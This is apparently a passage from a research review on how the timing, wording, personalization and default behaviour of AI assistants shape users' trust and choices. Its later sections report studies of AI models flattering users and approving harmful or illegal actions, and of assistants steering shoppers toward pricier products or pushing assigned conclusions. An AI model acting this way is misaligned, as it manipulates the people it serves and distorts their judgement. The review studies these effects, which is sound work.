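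Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop was in the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to ask again than in the fastest tenth. Because a vote only compares two answers, it can't measure this effect when both are slow.

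Visitors to a comparison site may not behave like ordinary users, so Chen and colleagues also analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free access. The typical reply took 6 seconds. When congestion slowed replies, users were again less likely to send another message, but this was clear only for the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4 and later models, the congestion estimate was slightly positive and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

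It is hard to tell whether fewer follow-up questions are good or bad for users, because the data don't show what people would have asked. Some people stop asking because they have what they need. But people also use follow-up questions to ask for a source or say that an answer looks wrong, so long waits could lead them to accept answers they would otherwise have questioned.

Replays, by contrast, had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked a second question. Visitors apparently rated those answers lower without losing interest in the chat.

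### A pause before the first word

Reasoning models often pause to work before they write anything the user can read. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this kind of pause on 240 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Participants completed three tasks with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some created something new, such as a slogan, and others gave advice, for example to a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home.

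The researchers randomly assigned each participant a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer. After that, the text always streamed at the same pace, so only the wait for the first word differed by design. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant on seven-point scales:

| Wait for the first word | Noticed a delay | Thoughtfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 27% | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 66% | 6.09 |
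| 20 seconds | 82% | 6.11 |

People found the AI's answers more thoughtful and more useful when they appeared after 9 seconds rather than 2. Answers that took 20 seconds seemed no more thoughtful than those that took 9, and their usefulness rating wasn't clearly different from the rating at either shorter delay. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% wrote that the AI seemed to be thinking or processing, and another 14% suspected a technical problem, such as a bad internet connection.

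Each person had their own conversation with the model this time, so the answers weren't identical. But everyone used the same model and the researchers assigned the waits at random, so the answers should have been about equally good in each group. A bigger concern is that the researchers excluded 63 people whose waits ran too far over the assigned time, which could have made the groups less comparable. The differences in ratings were also small, about a third of a point, with all the ratings close to 6.

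Felicia Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer could make a model appear more powerful than it is by slowing it down, and questioned whether that would be ethical. Her colleague Wen Yin noted that the participants weren't under time pressure. Someone with a deadline might be less impressed by a nine-second pause.

The benefit of a pause in this experiment is compatible with the result from compar:IA. During a pause before the first word, people can imagine what the AI is doing. Congestion can lengthen that pause, but it can also slow the text once it has started to appear, when people can judge the words they are reading. The compar:IA answers also typically took 20 seconds to finish. If extra time stops helping after about 9 seconds, as Tan and colleagues' ratings suggest, most of those answers may already have been too slow for more delay to make them look more thoughtful.

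In spoken conversation, delays of a few seconds seem to make people judge an AI character less favourably. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters waited 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds before replying. People rated characters with the longest delay as less competent and less engaging than those with the shortest, and were less willing to talk to them again. When asked afterwards which character they liked least, 33 of the 54 named one with the longest delay.

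People usually reply to each other in under a second, so a silence of 6.5 seconds from a hotel receptionist feels like something has gone wrong. People don't expect replies that fast in a typed chat. They can also look away from a chat window while they wait, whereas a character standing in front of them keeps staring at them.

Some of the characters filled the silence by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see", and others had a loading icon and a processing sound. The thinking gestures made the longer delays feel shorter, but neither version clearly made the characters seem more competent. This only weakly supports the idea that any sign of work makes an assistant seem more competent. Streamed text may also work differently from a loading icon, which shows only that the user has to wait, because it gives them something to read.

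### Do people trust faster answers more?

The best evidence that people trust fast answers comes from algorithms that make forecasts. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven experiments with 1,928 people in total. In one, participants imagined predicting a company's sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm. The researchers told them that each prediction had come quickly or slowly, using phrases such as "immediately" and "after a long pause". People rated its accuracy from 1 to 7:

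| Source | Fast prediction | Slow prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

People thought a slow prediction had taken more effort whether it came from a colleague or an algorithm, but they gave only the colleague credit for it. About 81% said predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% said it was easy for an algorithm, and taking a long time over a supposedly easy task isn't impressive.

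The disadvantage for slow algorithms was small in that experiment, but it can grow as people use them. In another experiment, one group saw only fast football predictions and the other saw only slow ones. The slow algorithm was 0.44 points behind the fast one on the first prediction and 0.78 points behind on the twelfth.

Efendić and colleagues also tested whether speed affects how people use predictions. They showed 200 people an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a response time. The times were random, about 1 to 3 seconds for fast predictions and 11 to 13 for slow ones. Participants then chose three predictions and earned 5 pence for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, compared with the roughly half expected if they had ignored the times. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league.

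This is good evidence that speed can affect reliance, at least when little money is at stake. But participants read the response times instead of waiting, and the predictions were brief forecasts rather than long advice.

The result may not apply to assistants that write essays or discuss career choices, because people may see these tasks as harder. In two further experiments, Efendić and colleagues told people whether each prediction was easy or difficult to make. When predictions were difficult, people rated slow ones as more accurate, although this combines the results for humans and algorithms. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports the effect in its title and suggests that a slower response may suit important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole.

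In two of the experiments with written answers, researchers asked people directly about trust, and neither experiment showed that people trusted faster answers more. Tan and colleagues detected no difference in trust between waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds, although the same people's ratings of thoughtfulness changed. Zhou and colleagues also detected no difference in trust between slow, medium and fast text, and average trust was lowest for the fast text. People trusted text less when it appeared backwards or in random order, and one participant said this looked like an error.

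Faster answers earn more trust in fewer situations than is commonly believed. They do so for forecasts that people think a machine should find easy. Similarly, in spoken conversation, slow replies make a character seem less competent. For written answers, the evidence shows either the opposite effect or no difference. An answer that appears all at once can seem worse than one that appears gradually, and a short pause can make an answer seem more thoughtful. Beyond a certain point, a longer wait mainly takes up more of users' time.

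Most of this evidence concerns what people think of an answer, not whether they follow it. A visitor to compar:IA can vote against an instant reply and still believe what it says. Tan and colleagues recorded something closer to reliance, how often people copied the assistant's text into the answer box, and found no detectable difference between the three waits. But pasting a slogan into a survey has few consequences. It remains unknown whether people are more likely to act on a wrong medical or financial answer when it appears word by word than when it appears all at once.

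## Fluent, long and confident wording

AI assistants usually write smooth, grammatical prose, even when the answer is wrong. Their answers also tend to be long. GPT-4's draft replies to cancer patients, for example, were about five times as long as the doctors' own. Readers might take smoothness or length as a sign that an answer is right.

Wording is part of an answer's content, so fluency, length and confidence are not strictly matters of delivery. The phrasing can still change while the claims and recommendation stay fixed, but this is easier with fluency than with length or confidence. Smoothing a clumsy sentence need not change its claim, whereas adding an explanation introduces new claims, and adding "I'm not sure" makes a claim about how likely the answer is to be right.

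### How ease comes to feel like truth

Someone who reads that Osorno is a city in Chile can check the claim against memory if they know the country. Most readers can't, but they do notice how easily they took in the sentence. According to fluency theory, they treat that ease as evidence that the claim is true.

Treating ease of reading as a sign of truth is often sensible. Statements are easier to read when they are familiar and fit with what the reader already knows, and true statements do so more often than false ones. But people notice the ease more readily than its cause. Clear type and short words also make reading easier, and a reader can mistake their effect for a sign that the claim is right. Once people realise that a bad font is making a text hard to read, they stop holding the difficulty against the text.

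Ease of reading is probably a worse guide to the accuracy of AI answers than of human ones. People who don't understand a subject often write about it awkwardly, which gives the reader some warning, but a language model can produce a polished explanation of a mistaken answer.

### Clear type and repeated claims

Reber and Schwarz tested the theory in 1999, in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to see. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.13).

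The effect of text contrast on whether people judge a statement true may be small or absent. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that varied the contrast between text and background. People read the high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them true any more often. A sudden switch from faint to clear text made no difference either. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with those of earlier studies, the effect of contrast looked less reliable than researchers had thought.

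Repetition also makes a claim easier to process, and its effect is much better established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement made it seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, even after a correction for publication bias. People who have already seen the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean are more willing to accept it, even if they know that the Pacific is larger.

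A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis objects to concluding that making words easier to understand matters more than making them easier to see, because nobody has checked that the two methods make reading easier by the same amount. The strong results for repetition don't establish that smoother prose would be as persuasive, because repetition may do more than make reading easier. Someone who remembers seeing a claim before may assume that several sources support it.

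People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the easy ones tended to be false, and afterwards they judged easy statements true less often. They learned this from colour contrast but also applied it to repeated statements. Users might learn the same from repeatedly catching errors in polished AI answers, but people often ask an assistant about things they can't check.

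The same reviewer notes that repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mixture of repeated and new claims than when every claim is repeated. If smooth prose works similarly, it should matter little when someone chooses between two equally polished AI answers, but more when an AI answer appears above a rambling but correct forum post.

### The same prediction in more persuasive words

Researchers could test phrasing directly by writing the same claims in smoother and rougher prose and asking people which they believe. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with persuasive style in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*.

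The researchers asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about the person, such as weekly study time, and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group got only the prediction. The others also got an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty.

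Marusich and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was borderline for the persuasive style, and the extreme style seemed to add less. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more often as the style became more persuasive. None of the explanations detectably changed how often people were right, perhaps partly because explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

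Having an explanation seems to have mattered more than its style. But comparing an explanation with no explanation doesn't test wording alone, because an explanation adds reasons, and in this study it also appeared word by word while people waited to answer. Comparing the three styles isolates wording better, but the extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. People also took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations.

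The experiment may understate the effect of style on ordinary users because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Fluency theory applies to readers who have no such feedback and so rely on how the text feels.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested length and expressed certainty together. They showed 179 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to trivia or exam-style questions. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, using only the model's explanation and their own knowledge.

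The explanations came in three lengths, each with three levels of certainty. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest versions had about nine words and gave only an answer and a level of certainty. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with no explanation, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

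Steyvers and colleagues used two measures to separate these effects. *Calibration error* is the gap between people's confidence and the share of answers that are right. Researchers group the answers by confidence level, then add up the following for all the levels:

share of answers at that level × |average confidence − share correct|

*Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

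Take an invented user who rates 100 answers, first with short explanations and then with long ones that make every answer seem five points more likely to be right:

| Answers | Correct | Confidence, short explanations | Confidence, long explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 36 | 90% | 95% |
| 40 | 20 | 60% | 65% |

With short explanations, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. Long explanations make the user more overconfident, which raises the error to 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.27. Discrimination stays at about 0.55, counting ties as half, because the user still ranks the answers in the same order.

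In the experiment, average discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are close to what guessing would produce, and the evidence favoured no real difference between them.

Most participants knew too little about the subjects to use the extra reasons to spot mistakes, so the reasons did not justify their greater confidence. It is less clear what raised their confidence, since a long explanation contains more arguments, looks like more work and may repeat itself. One explanation of a physics problem, for example, gave its answer in both its first and last sentences. Researchers could measure the effect of length alone by padding a short explanation with sentences that add no reasons.

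### "I am sure" and "I am not sure"

In the same experiment, the certainty a model expressed strongly affected people's confidence. They were most confident when the model wrote that it was sure of its answer, less confident when it was "somewhat sure", and least confident when it was "not sure". This happened with all three models and both types of question.

The shortest versions come closest to isolating the effect of the hedge, because they gave the same answer and differed by only a few words. But those words change what the answer claims. A reader who becomes less confident after "I am not sure" is taking the claim seriously, which is reasonable if the model is more likely to be wrong when it hedges. In this experiment, the researchers varied the wording without regard to how likely the model was to be right, but participants had no way of knowing that.

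An assistant could hedge more informatively than it usually does. Steyvers and colleagues measured a language model's internal confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations, written without any instructions about certainty, scored only 0.59 to 0.60. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

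To see whether better hedges would help, the researchers picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, because nobody had used an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence.

Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. People can learn from a hedge that an answer is doubtful and still not know a better one. A hedge might be more useful to someone who can look the answer up or leave the question blank.

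*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered people's trust in the system and made them agree with its answers less often.

### A familiar style or a personal argument

Assistants can also adapt their answers to the user. They might copy the user's manner, for example by using exclamation marks with an outgoing person, or connect an argument to the user's job and income. *Annie, Are You Okay?* tested these two approaches separately on 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market.

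Participants ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again. The assistant argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Some participants got *style-based personalization*, which adjusted features such as tone, punctuation, hedging and reply length to their personality scores. Some got *context-based personalization*, which tied the arguments to their circumstances and values. Others got both or neither. The recommended ranking, the evidence and the order of the arguments didn't depend on the kind of personalization.

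The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved from one to the other. If a participant ranked the companies B, A, C and the AI recommended A, B, C, the distance was 2. A participant who then adopted the AI's ranking moved 2 towards it. The largest possible move was 4.

| Personalization | Changed their ranking | Average move towards the AI |
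|---|---|---|
| Style absent | 40.8% | 1.25 |
| Style present | 53.3% | 1.22 |
| Context absent | 35.0% | 0.98 |
| Context present | 59.2% | 1.48 |

Context-based personalization clearly made people more likely to change their rankings and moved those rankings closer to the AI's. The 12.5-point difference for style was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't look like persuasion, because people who got the personalized style moved no closer to the AI's ranking.

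Still, the experiment tested style less strongly than context. On a seven-point scale, the personalized style raised people's ratings of how well the AI's way of communicating suited them from 4.72 to 5.23, while personal context raised their ratings of how much the advice drew on their situation from 3.39 to 5.57. A more noticeable style might have had more effect, and the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

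Personal context changed how people ranked the companies more than it changed their willingness to invest. When people rated how likely they were to invest in each company, personal context didn't detectably shift those ratings towards the AI's favourite.

Neither kind of personalization detectably changed how correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable people found the AI, but people who got personal context reported that it had influenced them more.

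### Warmth without more persuasion

Yazan and colleagues got a different result for personal context. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

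The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. A warm version added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". A contextualized version explained the arguments through analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A third version combined the two, and a fourth used neither.

The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal context alone reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the neutral one, and the 3.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

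Despite these differences, neither warmth nor context detectably changed people's decisions or their trust in the assistant. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more, even though they trusted its competence less.

Some people might have changed their decision simply because the researchers asked again, and the study had no group without an assistant to measure this. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so most changes were in the direction the assistant favoured. The decision was also hypothetical, and a wrong choice had no consequences for participants.

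The experiment doesn't fit well with a simple version of fluency theory. Warmth and context both made the answers easier to read, and context added about 21 words, yet each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone. Perhaps praise and personal references made people suspect that the assistant was trying to win them over. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and context were no longer significant. But length and readability changed along with the tone, so the analysis can't show which of these mattered.

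The two experiments' results on context may differ because they used personal details differently. An investor's age affects how long they can leave their money invested, and their income affects how much they can afford to lose. Tying an argument to these facts can give the investor a new reason to accept it. Explaining a flood budget through someone's hobby adds no reason to approve or reject the budget, and the analogy may distract from the argument. If this explanation is right, the stock experiment shows the influence of relevant content more than that of a personal touch.

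Earlier research also distinguishes between liking an assistant and following it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites work by Ruijten in which people thought better of a system whose style matched their personality, but were not more persuaded by it. A dominant style was more persuasive but less likeable. The paper also cites an experiment in which an AI's personality affected how trustworthy people found the AI, but not how much they gave to charity.

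Researchers can change the tone of a response while keeping its arguments fixed, but a developer who trains a model to be warmer may not be able to do the same. Yazan and colleagues cite evidence that such training can make a model less accurate and more likely to agree with its users. People who choose a friendlier assistant could therefore get different claims as well as a different tone.

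## Answers and settings that developers choose for users who specify nothing

A developer's training and settings determine whatever the user leaves unspecified. Some of these choices are defaults in the strict sense, meaning preselected options such as the model. Others are default output, meaning what the assistant produces when the user hasn't specified what they want.

Default output is mostly content, so experiments on it usually compare different words and can't isolate the effect of delivery. But unlike the experiments on wording and timing, they measure how far the same unrequested choices can shift the judgement of large numbers of people.

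### Filling in what the user left out

An assistant can respond to an incomplete request by asking questions or guessing. Asking also steers the user, though it seems to leave more of the choice to them. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes asking an assistant for a restaurant and getting questions about meat or fish, elegant or informal, and budget. By the end, he writes, the user feels that the assistant chose the restaurant. Someone who cares most about noise might never think to mention it if the assistant doesn't ask about it.

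Banchio and his colleagues make a theoretical argument. The assistant controls which options appear and in what order, but it doesn't know what the user likes, and the user makes the final choice. An assistant that always steers in the same way therefore persuades some users and leads others to ignore it, like a waiter who always starts with the most expensive dish. They conclude that varying the order works better. When an assistant recommends restaurants, this helps users if the developer wants them to find the best one, and can hurt them if the developer earns money from the restaurants.

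If the assistant guesses instead, it might tend to guess whatever is most common. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović looked for this kind of *status quo bias*, a preference for existing conditions over change, in advice that affects the climate. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), they tested 11 language models with nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and policy.

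The models showed only weak signs of status quo bias on everyday requests. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that 40% of the recipes were vegetarian or vegan and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. The researchers saw no strong sign of the bias in either. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. The suggestion may also be good advice, since that user probably has a charger at home.

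The models also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, the models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. One possible reason is that much of the text models learn from was written when fewer people drove electric cars.

### Keeping a policy because it exists

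The policy questions were a stricter test because the researchers changed only which option was already in place. In one example from ScholarPeer, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot says to keep it.

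There were 24 scenarios like this one, covering animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. The researchers presented each scenario with every whole-number trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six models answered all 4,800 versions. Another AI model sorted the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. On average, the models advised going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it was new.

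ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of advice to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. This doesn't mean that the models backed existing plans 7.5 times as often, because odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. The averages of 70% and 34% are odds of about 2.3 and 0.5, which give a ratio of about 4.5. The 7.5 probably comes from a statistical model that compares answers to matching scenarios, which tends to give a higher ratio.

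Some difference between the models' answers to the two versions is reasonable, because repealing a policy causes disruption and the policy's existence suggests that somebody once thought it worthwhile. But a gap of 36 points seems too large to justify on those grounds, especially as the prompts gave no information about how well the policy was working.

The gap might also come from a preference for the word "no". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* first compared models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. People didn't have this bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral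 advice*.

A model that simply tends to answer "no" would give both turbine answers, rejecting both the introduction of the pause and its repeal. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking both "Should we keep it?" and "Should we repeal it?" about the same existing policy. A model with a status quo bias would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, while one that tends to answer "no" would answer no to both.

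Status quo bias doesn't always make advice worse for the climate. In the turbine example, it led the chatbot to reject a new policy that would have raised emissions. But the researchers worry that most existing arrangements produce high emissions, so advice that favours them will tend to slow change. Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

The Waterloo study measured only what models write; no staffer read the advice and no policy changed. A consistent lean in the answers matters only if people follow it. Other experiments have tested whether they do, on the topics of history, shopping and personal conflicts.

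### Default answers about history

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which had either no political instructions or instructions to write with a liberal or conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

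Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |

The default summaries moved opinions by a tenth of a point, or 0.14 standard deviations, compared with Wikipedia. This effect is small, but it is about half the effect of asking the model for a liberal slant, and readers of the default summaries had no reason to expect a slant.

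The result is less secure than it looks in the table. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no clear effect on any of them, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this doesn't overturn the overall result, but a repeat of the experiment could easily find an effect smaller than a tenth of a point.

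Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either, so the experiment can show that the two sources lead readers to different opinions, but not which one is slanted. The researchers did find that GPT-4o tended to frame other similar events, including race riots and protests against unions, in a liberal way, even with simpler instructions.

The researchers also deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm views about them. He also called the effects modest and said they might add up over repeated chatbot use, which nobody has tested. They would add up only if the answers kept leaning the same way and readers remembered them between uses.

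### Paying more for a T-shirt

In a shopping experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer shoppers towards more expensive products within the budget.

People who used an AI spent more than people who searched, on products with similar user ratings. The largest increase, more than €1 on average, came from the AI that had instructions to steer users. An ordinary assistant had a smaller effect, so the €1 figure is an estimate of what a seller could achieve deliberately.

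Zac and Gal think the main cause is the choice of products. Amazon's search tends to put bestsellers first, while the assistants favoured established brands, which often cost more. Neither list is neutral, because shoppers didn't choose Amazon's ranking either. The steering version also used slightly warmer language, telling one shopper who wanted a black T-shirt that something slightly more expensive "could make a difference in comfort and style".

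People who used an AI reported less trust in it and found the task harder than people who searched, yet they spent more. Lower trust again did not come with lower reliance. The difficulty might explain some of the extra spending, because a tired shopper may take the first acceptable shirt. User ratings are also a rough measure of quality, so some people may have got a better shirt for their money.

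### Agreement as the default answer

Default answers also tend to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 AI models and people online replied to requests for personal advice. The models approved of what the user had done 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60. According to Stanford University (2026), the models often approved even when the user described something harmful or illegal.

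The researchers then had people discuss real conflicts from their own lives with an AI. People who talked to an agreeable AI were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people whose AI didn't flatter them. They also preferred the agreeable AI and were more willing to use it again. A developer that judged its assistant by user ratings would have concluded that agreeing with users made it better.

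The same study varied style separately from agreement and found that agreement affected people's view of their own fault. According to The Decoder, whether the AI sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to that view, although it did somewhat affect people's trust in the AI's moral judgement. This fits the earlier experiments on warmth and personality. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them from the effect of agreement.

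Another experiment tested more directly how an ordinary chatbot affects users who specify nothing. Hall and Hart (2026), whose work Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, had 438 people each choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a chatbot. One chatbot validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

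People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and wanted to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. People found the ordinary chatbot about as appealing and enjoyable as the validating one, and engaged with the problem about as deeply.

This suggests that leaving the tone unspecified is roughly the same as asking for agreement. But the experiment divided 438 people among three chatbots, so it could have missed a modest difference between the ordinary and validating ones. People can also feel that they have learned something when they haven't. Lee attributes the ordinary chatbot's behaviour to training that rewards answers people like, which makes users' past preferences the default for everyone.

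People seem to have trouble noticing this default. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. One experiment tested the one-sided facts in an agreeable answer separately from the validation. The facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while the validation mainly increased their enjoyment. A developer who removed the validation could therefore leave most of the effect on attitudes in place.

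The models' tendency to agree with users may also explain some of the policy results. The University of Waterloo describes the models as reinforcing decisions the user had already made. A staffer who asks about an existing policy may seem to have written it, and advising them to keep it is a way of agreeing with them.

### Settings that stand unless someone changes them

Memory is a default setting in the strict sense, but it influences people by changing the content of the assistant's answers. An assistant that stores details about a user can tailor its replies to them, and a user who never opens the settings may not know that it does. Researchers at Penn State and MIT found that this kind of personalisation can make a chatbot more likely to agree with users or mirror their views during long conversations.

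Companies seldom publish how many people change such settings. The best-known figures concern the choice of model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted them on X in August 2025. Before that month, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to ask for one by picking it from a menu or pressing a button. GPT-5 then began deciding for them whether a question needed reasoning. Altman gave the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day:

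| | Before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Subscribers to the Plus plan | 7% | 24% |

On a typical day, 93% of Plus subscribers did not use the reasoning models they were paying for. Many may not have needed to, since reasoning takes longer and a request for a birthday message doesn't require it. Others might have used one on a different day. But more than three times as many subscribers used a reasoning model once they no longer had to choose it.

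The increase can't all be attributed to the change in the default, because OpenAI released a new model at the same time, which people were curious about, and changed how much each plan could use. No group of users kept the old menu for comparison. The figures fit the idea that the main obstacle was working out which model to use, but a fair test would give some users the automatic choice and others the menu, with the same models and limits for both groups.

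Some default settings are hard or impossible to change. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of AI features added to 53 existing programs. On X, turning off the use of personal data to train AI took five steps. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the list of conversations, and users couldn't remove it. Strava, an exercise-tracking app, added AI comments to users' activities and gave them no way to turn the comments off.

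Other features made refusal temporary or awkward. Google Play let people postpone an AI feature but not decline it permanently. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, each new database came with a field for AI summaries. Users could delete other fields, but could only "ignore" this one. Pressing the space bar could also open Notion's assistant, so people sometimes started it by accident.

Only some of these are defaults. Data sharing on X is one, but a feature that users can't turn off is not, because they can't opt out of it. Putting the assistant at the top of Snapchat's list only makes it more prominent. A company that counted accidental presses of the space bar as use of a feature would overestimate how much people wanted it.

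The collection shows that such designs exist in widely used programs, but not how common they are. Beignon and colleagues give no counts because they were looking for AI that companies imposed on users, and they gathered examples from their own software, friends and social media. They also didn't measure how many people had tried to turn the features off. The five steps on X may stop many people or only a few. The Afghan savings experiment is a reason for caution, because most employees there didn't switch even though it took only one text message.

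### Evidence from search engines

The closest causal evidence on settings comes from web search, where most people use Google and the default often determines which engine opens. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with American desktop computer users. They changed different parts of the choice for different people to separate several explanations.

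When some Google users had to choose a search engine with no default, the market share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. If people had been staying with Google mainly because switching was a nuisance, many more should have left when they had to choose anyway.

Allcott and colleagues paid one group of people to use Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted came to think better of it, and about a third preferred to keep using it after the payments ended. For another group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, and many never changed it back. The researchers attribute this to lasting inattention, since these people could have switched back at any time.

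Removing the default did little because people shown a list of search engines pick the name they know. Reversing it did a lot, since people who find themselves using Bing may discover that it works well enough, or may not notice. The researchers estimate that correcting people's beliefs and removing the obstacles to choosing would together raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

For AI assistants, this suggests that a screen asking new users to pick a model would change less than its designers might hope, because most people would choose the name they recognised. It also supports the earlier prediction that having users try another model on their own questions would change more. By the same reasoning, a company can win users by making its own assistant open first, even if the alternatives are only a click away.

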